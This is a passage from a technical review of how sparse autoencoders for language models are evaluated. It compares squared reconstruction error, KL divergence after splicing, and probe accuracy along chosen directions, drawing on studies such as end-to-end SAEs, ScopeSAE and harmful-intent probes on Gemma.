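Penalizing the error at later layers mostly solves this problem. In the last layers, the third SAE's reconstruction error is extremely close to the ordinary SAE's, and the third SAE still needs only about half as many active directions. Its error remains higher at layer 6, where its loss doesn't include squared error. Braun and colleagues found a direction there that the ordinary SAE reconstructs faithfully and the third SAE does not, but that direction matters little to the output. A high squared error at the SAE's own layer can therefore be harmless.

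Lee and Heimersheim found a sign that end-to-end SAEs rely on unusual activations. As they lengthened each SAE's error vectors, the KL divergence for ordinary SAEs rose about as fast as it did for the covariance-matched baseline. For both kinds of end-to-end SAE, it stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. Daniel Lee (2024) suggested in a forum post on the same experiments that end-to-end training lowers the KL divergence by placing errors outside the space that activations normally occupy. If so, a low KL divergence wouldn't show that the dictionary contains the features the model uses. Individual directions from end-to-end SAEs also did not affect the output more than those from ordinary SAEs, but the comparison held L0 equal, which may not be fair to SAEs that need fewer active directions.

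Braun and colleagues anticipate another objection, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the training target. They reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the model's performance, so it is right to train on performance directly. This is a reasonable goal, but it gives up the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued, because a good splice score after end-to-end training is no longer separate evidence that the directions are real.

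### A short fine-tune on the output

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training in Braun and colleagues' experiments. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit comes from a brief final stage. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then used the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5 and 10 percent of a typical training run, to train on a mixture:

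$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is recomputed for every batch and treated as a constant when calculating the gradient. If the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 200 and both terms contribute 50. The total stays at the scale of the squared error, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training still works. A fixed weight would need tuning for each model and layer, since the ratio of the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000 across them.

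The fine-tune removed 20 to 50 percent of the increase in cross-entropy caused by the reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 and 160 active directions, but did worse with 20, where the training had not yet converged. With 160 active directions, training on squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training, or slightly better. Squared error is therefore a better guide to the reconstruction's effect on the model's output when the SAE has more active directions.

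Karvonen also tried low-rank adapters, which are small trainable changes to a network's weights. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE gave more than half the benefit of the full fine-tune, and small additions after the SAE gave about 60 percent. Applying these repairs after the fine-tune brought little further improvement, so they and the fine-tune seem to correct the same error.

The correction adds little squared error for a simple reason. At a minimum of the squared error, a small change of size $\epsilon$ to the SAE's weights raises the squared error only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. The KL divergence is not at its minimum there, so the same change can lower it in proportion to $\epsilon$. At first, then, the KL divergence can fall by more than the squared error rises. Karvonen found that training on the mixture avoids substantial damage to either objective, while training on KL divergence alone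 degrades reconstruction. He attributes the degradation to the many paths through the model that lead to the same output.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects on interpretability. On SAEBench, ReLU SAEs improved substantially at single-feature probing and at RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's location, while leaving others alone. But they became worse at removing a spurious cue from a classifier. A smaller increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation still helps circuit analysis, where researchers trace how features affect one another, because less of the model's behavior passes through the unexplained error.

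### Can a worse reconstruction predict better?

When Zeng and colleagues replaced activations with their SAE's reconstructions, the model's cross-entropy fell below its original value. They argue that their SAE has higher squared error because it removes parts of the activation that don't help prediction, not because it reconstructs poorly.

ScopeSAE, their method, chooses a layer separately for each token. At each layer from 3 to 11, it multiplies the activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the next token, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the prediction. It then picks the layer with the highest normalized score. One TopK SAE learns to reconstruct all the chosen activations, and the splice replaces each token's activation at its chosen layer. These are the results with 64 active directions:

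| SAE | Normalized error | KL divergence | Change in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 | −0.20 |
| ScopeSAE, decoder fine-tuned on KL | | 98 | +0.07 |
| TopK, layer 11 | 0.13 | 109 | +0.10 |
| RouteSAE, learned choice of layer | 0.17 | 83 | +0.11 |
| ReLU, layer 11 | 0.36 | 651 | |
| Gated, layer 11 | 0.36 | 659 | |

The KL divergences are probably summed over 512-token texts, since the training code sums them that way. The divergence would then be about 0.97 per token for ScopeSAE and 0.21 for the TopK SAE. So ScopeSAE's reconstruction changes the model's predictions a great deal, and its higher squared error correctly reflects this. Cross-entropy is the only one of the three scores on which ScopeSAE looks better than TopK.

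Choosing the layer by looking at the correct next token could leak the answer. Zeng and colleagues checked this by using the model's own top guess, and cross-entropy fell by about the same amount, 0.206. When they applied the layer choice to ordinary SAEs trained separately on each layer, cross-entropy rose by 0.081. Neither the leak nor the choice of layer alone explains the gain.

The gain is uneven across tokens. Where the model's top guess was already right, cross-entropy fell by 0.44, so the probability of the correct token rose by about 55 percent on average. Where the guess was wrong, cross-entropy rose by 0.14. We would expect this if the splice simply makes the model more confident in its top guess. A useful control would be to sharpen the original model's probabilities without an SAE, which might have the same effect.

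The original loss also looks unusually high. The reported loss of 3.778 after the splice implies an original loss of about 3.98, whereas GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model, has a loss of 3.14 in Braun and colleagues' test on similar web text. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the losses aren't strictly comparable. But all the models in the ScopeSAE experiments are instruction-tuned, and a model trained for conversation may be badly calibrated on raw web text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the splice lowered cross-entropy by 1.15, such a large improvement that something was probably impairing the unmodified model's predictions.

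Zeng and colleagues support their explanation by splitting the error vector into a part along the prediction gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back to the reconstruction raised cross-entropy by 0.33, and adding the parallel part lowered it by 0.11. They conclude that the SAE helps by removing the perpendicular part. But to first order, a change perpendicular to the gradient doesn't affect the prediction. The 0.33 increase means the error is too large for that approximation to hold, so the perpendicular part can still matter to the model.

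The fine-tuning experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems for Zeng and colleagues' claim that the gain depends on a special structure in the decoder. Training the decoder to match the original model's predictions removed the gain, but any SAE that closely reproduces those predictions must also reproduce the original loss. The experiment therefore shows that the gain depends on changing the model's predictions, which is a drawback for a tool meant to explain the model.

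### How closely squared error and splice damage agree

The best practical argument for squared error is that it takes less computation. Karvonen estimates that training six SAEs at a middle layer on KL divergence instead multiplies the computation spent on running the language model by up to 48. This training needs two forward passes and a backward pass, about four times the work of one forward pass. It has to run all the layers instead of stopping halfway, which doubles the work, and the six SAEs can't share stored activations, which multiplies it by up to six. Training on KL divergence also rules out shuffling activations from different texts, a step that helps ordinary training.

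Squared error is a fair proxy for splice damage when the SAEs reconstruct the same activations. The table gives rank correlations calculated from published scores, where 1 means that lower error always goes with less damage:

| Scores from | What differs | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarawatula and Klindt | SAE design and whitening | 4 | 1.00 |
| Zeng and colleagues | SAE method, one model | 5 | 0.87 |
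| Lawson and colleagues | Layer of Pythia-70M | 5 | 0.50 |
| Delisle and Tan | Model | 9 | −0.08 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Model | 4 | −0.80 |

Lawson and colleagues and Delisle and Tan measure damage with cross-entropy, Zeng and colleagues use KL divergence, and Sarawatula and Klindt use SAEBench's prediction-preservation score. Each correlation rests on so few cases that its exact value means little, but the pattern agrees with the smooth relation Gao and colleagues found among dictionaries that differ only in size. The relation weakens across layers and disappears across models, whose activations differ in both variance and sensitivity.

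Even for a single model, an SAE that explains more variance may not give a lower loss than one trained with a different objective. Residualized SAEs explain less variance than ordinary ones but usually give the model a lower loss, and end-to-end SAEs are a more extreme case. Researchers therefore need the splice test to choose between dictionaries trained in different ways.

The splice test can't replace squared error, though, because only squared error penalizes a reconstruction that produces the right output through different activations in later layers. If the squared error is zero, every later layer receives its original input and the output doesn't change. But the same output doesn't guarantee the same activations, as Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE shows. Reporting the error at later layers beside the KL divergence would reveal these differences without penalizing an SAE for omitting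 variance that the model never uses.

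## Error along probe, unembedding and principal directions

The splice test measures the damage to the model's whole prediction, but an analyst often cares about one thing the activation represents, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful. The FVU along a single direction measures how well an SAE reconstructs that part of the activation, even if the direction accounts for little of the variance. Published measurements of this kind seem scarce. The closest experiments train classifiers on reconstructions. In one from Google DeepMind, the classifier lost almost no performance on familiar kinds of prompt but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.

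### The FVU of one direction

For a direction $u$ of length 1, the score $\text{FVU}_u$ is the mean squared projection of the error on $u$, divided by the variance of the activation's projection on $u$. The pooled FVU is a weighted average of these scores over a full set of perpendicular directions. An analyst can compute $\text{FVU}_u$ for any $u$, but the scores for overlapping directions generally can't be combined this way to give the pooled FVU.

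A low pooled FVU guarantees little about a small direction. The error's projection on $u$ can't be longer than the error itself, so if $u$ holds a share $w_u$ of the variance,

$$\text{FVU}_u \le \frac{\text{FVU}}{w_u}.$$

With a pooled FVU of 0.42 percent, the FVU along a direction that holds 10 percent of the variance is at most 4.2 percent. For a direction that holds 0.1 percent, the limit is 420 percent, so the reconstruction could lose all the variance along that direction.

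A dominant PC1 can distort this score too. Take the earlier example, where PC1 has a variance of 970 and the SAE reconstructs it exactly, and spread the remaining variance of 30 and the squared error of 4.2 evenly over the other 767 directions of GPT-2. The score for $u$ then depends on how much $u$ overlaps with PC1:

| Cosine between $u$ and PC1 | FVU of $u$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% |
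| 0.1 | 0.06% |

A slight overlap between a direction $u$ and PC1 inflates the denominator of the fraction of variance explained along $u$, which makes $u$ look well reconstructed. Analysts can avoid this by first removing the PC1 component from $u$, or by comparing the error with the difference they care about, such as the gap between two classes.

### A spectrum over principal components

Plotting the score for each principal component, from the largest variance to the smallest, shows where an SAE leaves its error. The curve should rise, and a rise alone isn't a defect. Information theory gives a reference shape. If activations followed a normal distribution and a code could use only a fixed number of bits, the lowest squared error would come from leaving the same error $D$ along every component with a variance above $D$ and dropping the rest. With $D = 1$:

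| Variance of the component | Squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 970 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |

An SAE is not a code of this kind, so only large departures from the shape are informative. A score well above 100 percent on a small component means the SAE adds noise there. A high score on a large component suggests that the component carries a signal the dictionary can't express with few active directions.

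Measurements of the error along each of the smaller principal components seem to be rare. Delisle and Tan separate only PC1 from the rest. Their figures for GPT-2 imply an FVU below 0.0014 percent along PC1, against 14.1 percent for all the other directions pooled. The second figure is an average, so the SAE could be dropping some small components entirely.

### Unembedding vectors and word scores

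Each word's score is the dot product of the final normalized activation $h$ with that word's unembedding vector, so an error in $h$ along this vector is an error in the score. Raising every score equally does no harm, so the useful directions are differences between two unembedding vectors, $u_a - u_b$:

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the difference between the two words' biases, which is zero in many models. An error of 0.69 along $u_a - u_b$ doubles or halves the odds between the two words.

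Suppose the log-odds of "he" over "she" vary across tokens with a standard deviation of 4, and the SAE's error along this direction has a standard deviation of 1. The FVU is then 1/16, or about 6 percent. At log-odds of 6, an error of 1 toward "she" lowers the probability of "he" only from 99.8 to 99.3 percent, counting just these two words. At log-odds of 0.5, the same error lowers it from 62 to 38 percent, which makes "she" the more likely word. The FVU along an unembedding direction should therefore be reported with the error on tokens where the two words are almost equally likely.

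This reading is exact only at the end of the network. At a middle layer, the error along an unembedding vector captures only the error's direct effect on the output, and later layers also use other directions to compute word scores. Testing a middle layer therefore requires replacing the activations with their reconstruction and measuring how much the score difference changes at the output.

### Probe directions

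A probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from the activation, and its weight vector is a direction in activation space. Analysts can apply a probe trained on the original activations to the reconstructions without retraining the probe (a frozen probe), or train a new probe on the reconstructions (a refitted probe). These two tests can lead to different conclusions about reconstruction quality, and either conclusion can differ from the one based on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

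Suppose the component along $u$ averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, both equally common, with a normal spread of 0.5 within each class. A probe with its threshold at zero is 97.7 percent accurate. The table shows three possible reconstructions, assuming that no other direction carries the property:

| What the SAE returns along $u$ | FVU of $u$ | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
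| Half the true value, plus 0.5 | 45% | 75% | 97.7% |
| The average for the token's class | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| The spread within the class, without the class difference | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Halving and shifting the component along the probe direction moves one class onto the threshold, so a frozen probe misclassifies half of that class, but a refitted probe moves its threshold and loses no accuracy. Replacing the component with its class average loses a fifth of the variance and makes classification perfect. FVU rises with any difference from the original, whereas a refitted probe's accuracy falls only when the reconstruction loses information that separates the classes. A frozen probe is closer to how the model uses the reconstruction, because the layers that read it can't adjust to it either.

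### Equal error with different readouts

Deshpande gives a precise account of what squared error leaves undetermined about refitted readouts. He uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the weights. Let the rows of $X$ be the activations of $n$ tokens, and let $G = XX^\top$ be the table of dot products between these tokens. For any list of target values $y$, one per token, the regression predicts

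$$G\,(G + n\lambda I)^{-1}\,y .$$

Replacing the activations with their reconstructions gives a second set of predictions. The distortion for the target $y$ is the squared length of the difference between the two sets of predictions. The sum of this distortion over a full set of perpendicular targets weights every target equally.

His proof that SAEs with equal error and equal sparsity can distort a regression's predictions differently uses two tokens and two coordinates. In his illustration, the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE A returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and SAE B returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Each uses one active direction per token and has a total squared error of 0.25. If the target is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, and $\lambda = 0.5$, regression on the activations predicts 0.5 for the first token. Regression on SAE B's output also predicts 0.5, but regression on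 SAE A's predicts 0.69, a distortion (squared difference) of 0.037. For the opposite target, SAE A has no distortion and SAE B has 0.037. Neither SAE is better overall, and you can't tell from the squared error which target each one preserves.

The example also shows that an SAE can distort information without losing it. The prediction of 0.69 is closer to the true value of 1 than the original prediction was. The difference comes from the regression penalty, without which all three regressions would predict both tokens exactly. Information is lost in a more ordinary case, where two directions have the same variance and each of two SAEs drops a different one. The SAEs have the same squared error but lose different properties.

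### The cost of leaving out a direction

Deshpande next replaces the SAE with a simpler compressor that may use only a fixed number of directions, the same ones for every token. Let $\sigma^2$ be the sum of the squared projections on a direction over the $n$ tokens. Omitting the direction costs

$$\sigma^2 \ \text{ in squared error}, \qquad \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\lambda}\right)^2 \ \text{ in distortion.}$$

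| $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$ | Cost in squared error (units of $n\lambda$) | Cost in distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

Squared error and the distortion cost rank the directions in the same order, but the distortion cost levels off near 1, so a direction ten times as large as another matters only slightly more once both are easy to read. For directions below the penalty $\lambda$, the distortion cost falls faster than the squared error as the directions shrink. Preserving readouts in general therefore doesn't protect very small directions unless $\lambda$ is also small.

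The order can change if some targets matter more than others. In the simplest case, where the important targets line up with the principal directions, each direction's distortion cost is multiplied by its importance. The direction at 1 in the table ranks above the one at 100 if it is about four times as important. If squared errors were weighted the same way, it would have to be a hundred times as important.

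Squared error is still necessary. Deshpande proves that the total distortion is zero exactly when all the dot products between tokens are unchanged, and applying the same rotation to every activation leaves them unchanged. Probes refitted to the rotated reconstructions would work perfectly, but the reconstructions would be useless to the model. He also proves that, for activations of bounded size and a fixed penalty, a small enough squared error keeps the distortion small, but a small distortion doesn't imply a small squared error. His training loss therefore combines the two.

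### Training an SAE to preserve readouts

In a simulation with known sparse features, Deshpande declared a group of weak features important. Training with this information lowered the distortion on new targets from the group by about a quarter without raising the squared error, and the improvement appeared in all ten runs. Without the declaration, the combined loss lowered overall distortion by a median of 15.5 percent, but the median squared error rose by 12.4 percent.

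The main test compared three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs trained on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 16,384 directions, with a target of 32 active ones, and trained on 100 million tokens. The two SAEs in a pair had the same initialization and training text, but one used squared error alone and the other the combined loss. The weight of the distortion term was the smallest one that, in earlier, shorter runs, reduced distortion by at least 10 percent without raising squared error by more than 1 percent. Compared with squared error alone, the combined loss reduced distortion by 10.6, 11.4 and 10.8 percent in the three pairs, and squared error by 0.06 to 0.31 percent.

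Averages again hide differences between readouts. For random targets, the combined loss was clearly better on 67 to 69 percent and clearly worse on 9 to 10 percent. These targets are arbitrary patterns of values over groups of 128 tokens, not concepts. Without a penalty, a regression with 768 coordinates could normally fit any such pattern exactly, so the measure depends on the penalty and is weak evidence of how well a probe would do on new text. The advantage varied in size but remained when Deshpande changed the penalty and the group size.

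The improvement also carried over unevenly to other tests:

| Test | Result of the combined loss, compared with squared error alone |
|---|---|
| KL divergence after the splice, web text | 1.0 to 2.6 percent lower |
| Choosing the right name in a sentence, accuracy | 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower |
| Error in the score difference between the two names | 0.08 to 0.12 higher |
| Probes on five SAE features, one pair for Pythia-160M | AUROC 0.004 lower |

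The name test is a standard task in circuit research. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Unmodified GPT-2 was correct on 99.7 percent of the 2,048 prompts. The score difference between the two names equals the difference between their unembedding vectors applied at the output, so the test directly measures error along an unembedding direction after the remaining layers have processed the reconstruction. The result got worse in all three pairs, although refitted readouts, squared error and average KL divergence all improved. Deshpande stresses that his guarantees cover only readouts refitted to the reconstruction, so they don't apply to GPT-2's later layers, whose weights are fixed.

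AUROC, in the last row, is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In Pythia, ordinary probes refitted on the full reconstruction did about equally well with both SAEs across 113 tasks, so lower distortion on arbitrary targets did not help with concepts that people had labelled. This comparison covers one pair of SAEs trained on 25 million tokens.

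### Probes on SAE features

Most probing studies of SAEs train classifiers on the coefficients of the active directions instead of the reconstruction. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each SAE probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average values at the last token differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five standard methods applied to the activation itself.

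To imitate a practitioner, they chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When SAE probes were available, they chose one in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. In one example of failure on new data, an SAE feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones.

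These results give some support to squared error as a proxy for probe performance within one family of SAEs. Probes did better on SAEs with a higher L0, which also have lower error, and dictionary width made little difference. But across eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, newer designs did not give significantly better probes. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for such tasks, because newer designs had improved it at a fixed sparsity without improving sparse probing.

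A probe on SAE features may perform poorly because the reconstruction has lost the property, or because the property is preserved but spread over more features than the probe is allowed to use. A probe on the reconstruction distinguishes these cases because it can combine all the active directions.

### Probes on reconstructions

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran this test. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in prompts. The 4,046 training examples included harmful and harmless requests, some wrapped in jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals) or in instructions that make a harmful request harmless, such as asking the model to count its words. The 3,850 examples in the unfamiliar set came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks and instructions.

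A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The table shows how much worse a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction performed:

| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

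If these losses are in AUROC, the probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions misranks about one in twenty pairs of unfamiliar prompts, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the probe on activations. The post calls the loss "significantly worse" in its summary and "slightly worse" in its discussion. Both descriptions fit, depending on the column. Fine-tuning on chat data removed only about a fifth of the loss on unfamiliar prompts.

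Redundancy probably explains the contrast. Many directions correlate with harmful intent in the training data, and a probe on the reconstruction needs only some of them. New jailbreaks break some of these correlations, and the directions that still work may be among those the SAE reconstructs badly. Alternatively, the SAE may make larger errors on unusual prompts in general. Measuring the FVU along the activation probe's direction, separately for familiar and unfamiliar prompts, would help distinguish these explanations.

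How a study combines tokens also affects how much loss it can detect. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) averages the reconstruction over all the tokens in a text, then trains classifiers on the result for four text tasks, including sentiment and grammatical acceptability. If errors on different tokens were independent, averaging over 50 tokens would cut their variance to a fiftieth, while a property present on every token would remain. Probes on averaged reconstructions are therefore an easier test than probes on a single token, like the last-token probes of Kantamneni and colleagues.

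### Probes on error vectors

Published probes trained on the error vector seem to be hard to find. Such a probe would test whether a property remains in what the SAE left out. A linear probe's score splits exactly into two parts,

$$u \cdot x = u \cdot \hat{x} + u \cdot e,$$

so researchers could report how much of the gap between the classes lies in each. If 90 percent of the gap is in the reconstruction, the SAE preserves most of the property along this direction.

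Accuracy on the error would be harder to interpret alone, because a refitted probe isn't affected by scale. Suppose an SAE returns every activation at 90 percent of its length. The error is then a tenth of the activation, and a probe on the error is as accurate as a probe on the original. But the reconstruction also contains the property in full, and squared error is only 1 percent of the squared length. High accuracy on the error means that the SAE lost the property only if accuracy on the reconstruction is low. Reporting accuracy on the activation, the reconstruction and the error alongside the SAE's FVE would show when the SAE loses a property despite leaving little variance unexplained.

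### How reliable probing benchmarks are

Differences between SAEs on probing tests are often a few points or less, so the noise in the tests matters. Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench by re-evaluating a fixed SAE with new random seeds, comparing scores with the truth on synthetic data, and checking whether the metrics could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two metrics, the tests of removing a spurious cue and of disrupting one class without affecting others, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and he advises against using them. Whitening seemed to help ReLU SAEs most on these same two tests.

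The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing called sae-probes, but it still separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. Deshpande measured the 0.004 loss in AUROC with this procedure. AUROC fell in all ten repetitions of the probes, so noise in the probe training is an unlikely cause, but another pair of SAEs might give a different result. Whitening and cosine scoring improved probing by much more, 3 to 12 percentage points, although those studies used SAEBench's probing test.

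### Who chooses the directions

An analyst who scores an SAE along probe directions has to choose which properties to probe for, so the score can miss a badly reconstructed property that nobody thought to include.

The directions can also be mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues found a shortcut in one of their tasks, telling human text from text written by ChatGPT, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Their standard probe responded most strongly to punctuation, so an FVU along its direction would mostly measure how well the SAE reconstructs punctuation. In a test of grammatical acceptability, a majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find a shortcut in their own data, where only the harmless prompts contained questions, and fixed it before training the probes.

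Even a clean label may describe a concept that the model doesn't use. A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that the model might have its own version of harmful intent, correlated at 0.98 with the human one. If an SAE reconstructed the model's version exactly and nothing else, it would miss about 4 percent of the variance of the human version ($1 - 0.98^2$). A probe could then fail on new data that separates the two, even if the SAE still represented the concept the model uses. The commenter proposed predicting the model's later behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the human label.

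Sam Marks objected in the same discussion that sparse probing doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations completely. He thought even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalize much better than dense ones. This is a good objection to judging SAEs by probes on a few features. It applies less to probes on reconstructions, because a perfect SAE would return the activation unchanged and every probe would keep its accuracy.

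Sets of directions that an analyst doesn't choose also have limits. Principal components come from the data, but a component can have a large variance and little effect on the model, or the reverse. Unembedding vectors come from the model and cover its whole vocabulary, but they describe only the last step of the computation.

Synthetic data avoids the problem because researchers know the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, linear probes on the activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. As with real models, the gap between the probes and the SAE includes both information the SAE failed to reconstruct and information it reconstructed but split among the wrong features. Also scoring each true direction on the reconstruction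 would separate the two, at least for activations that resemble the synthetic ones.
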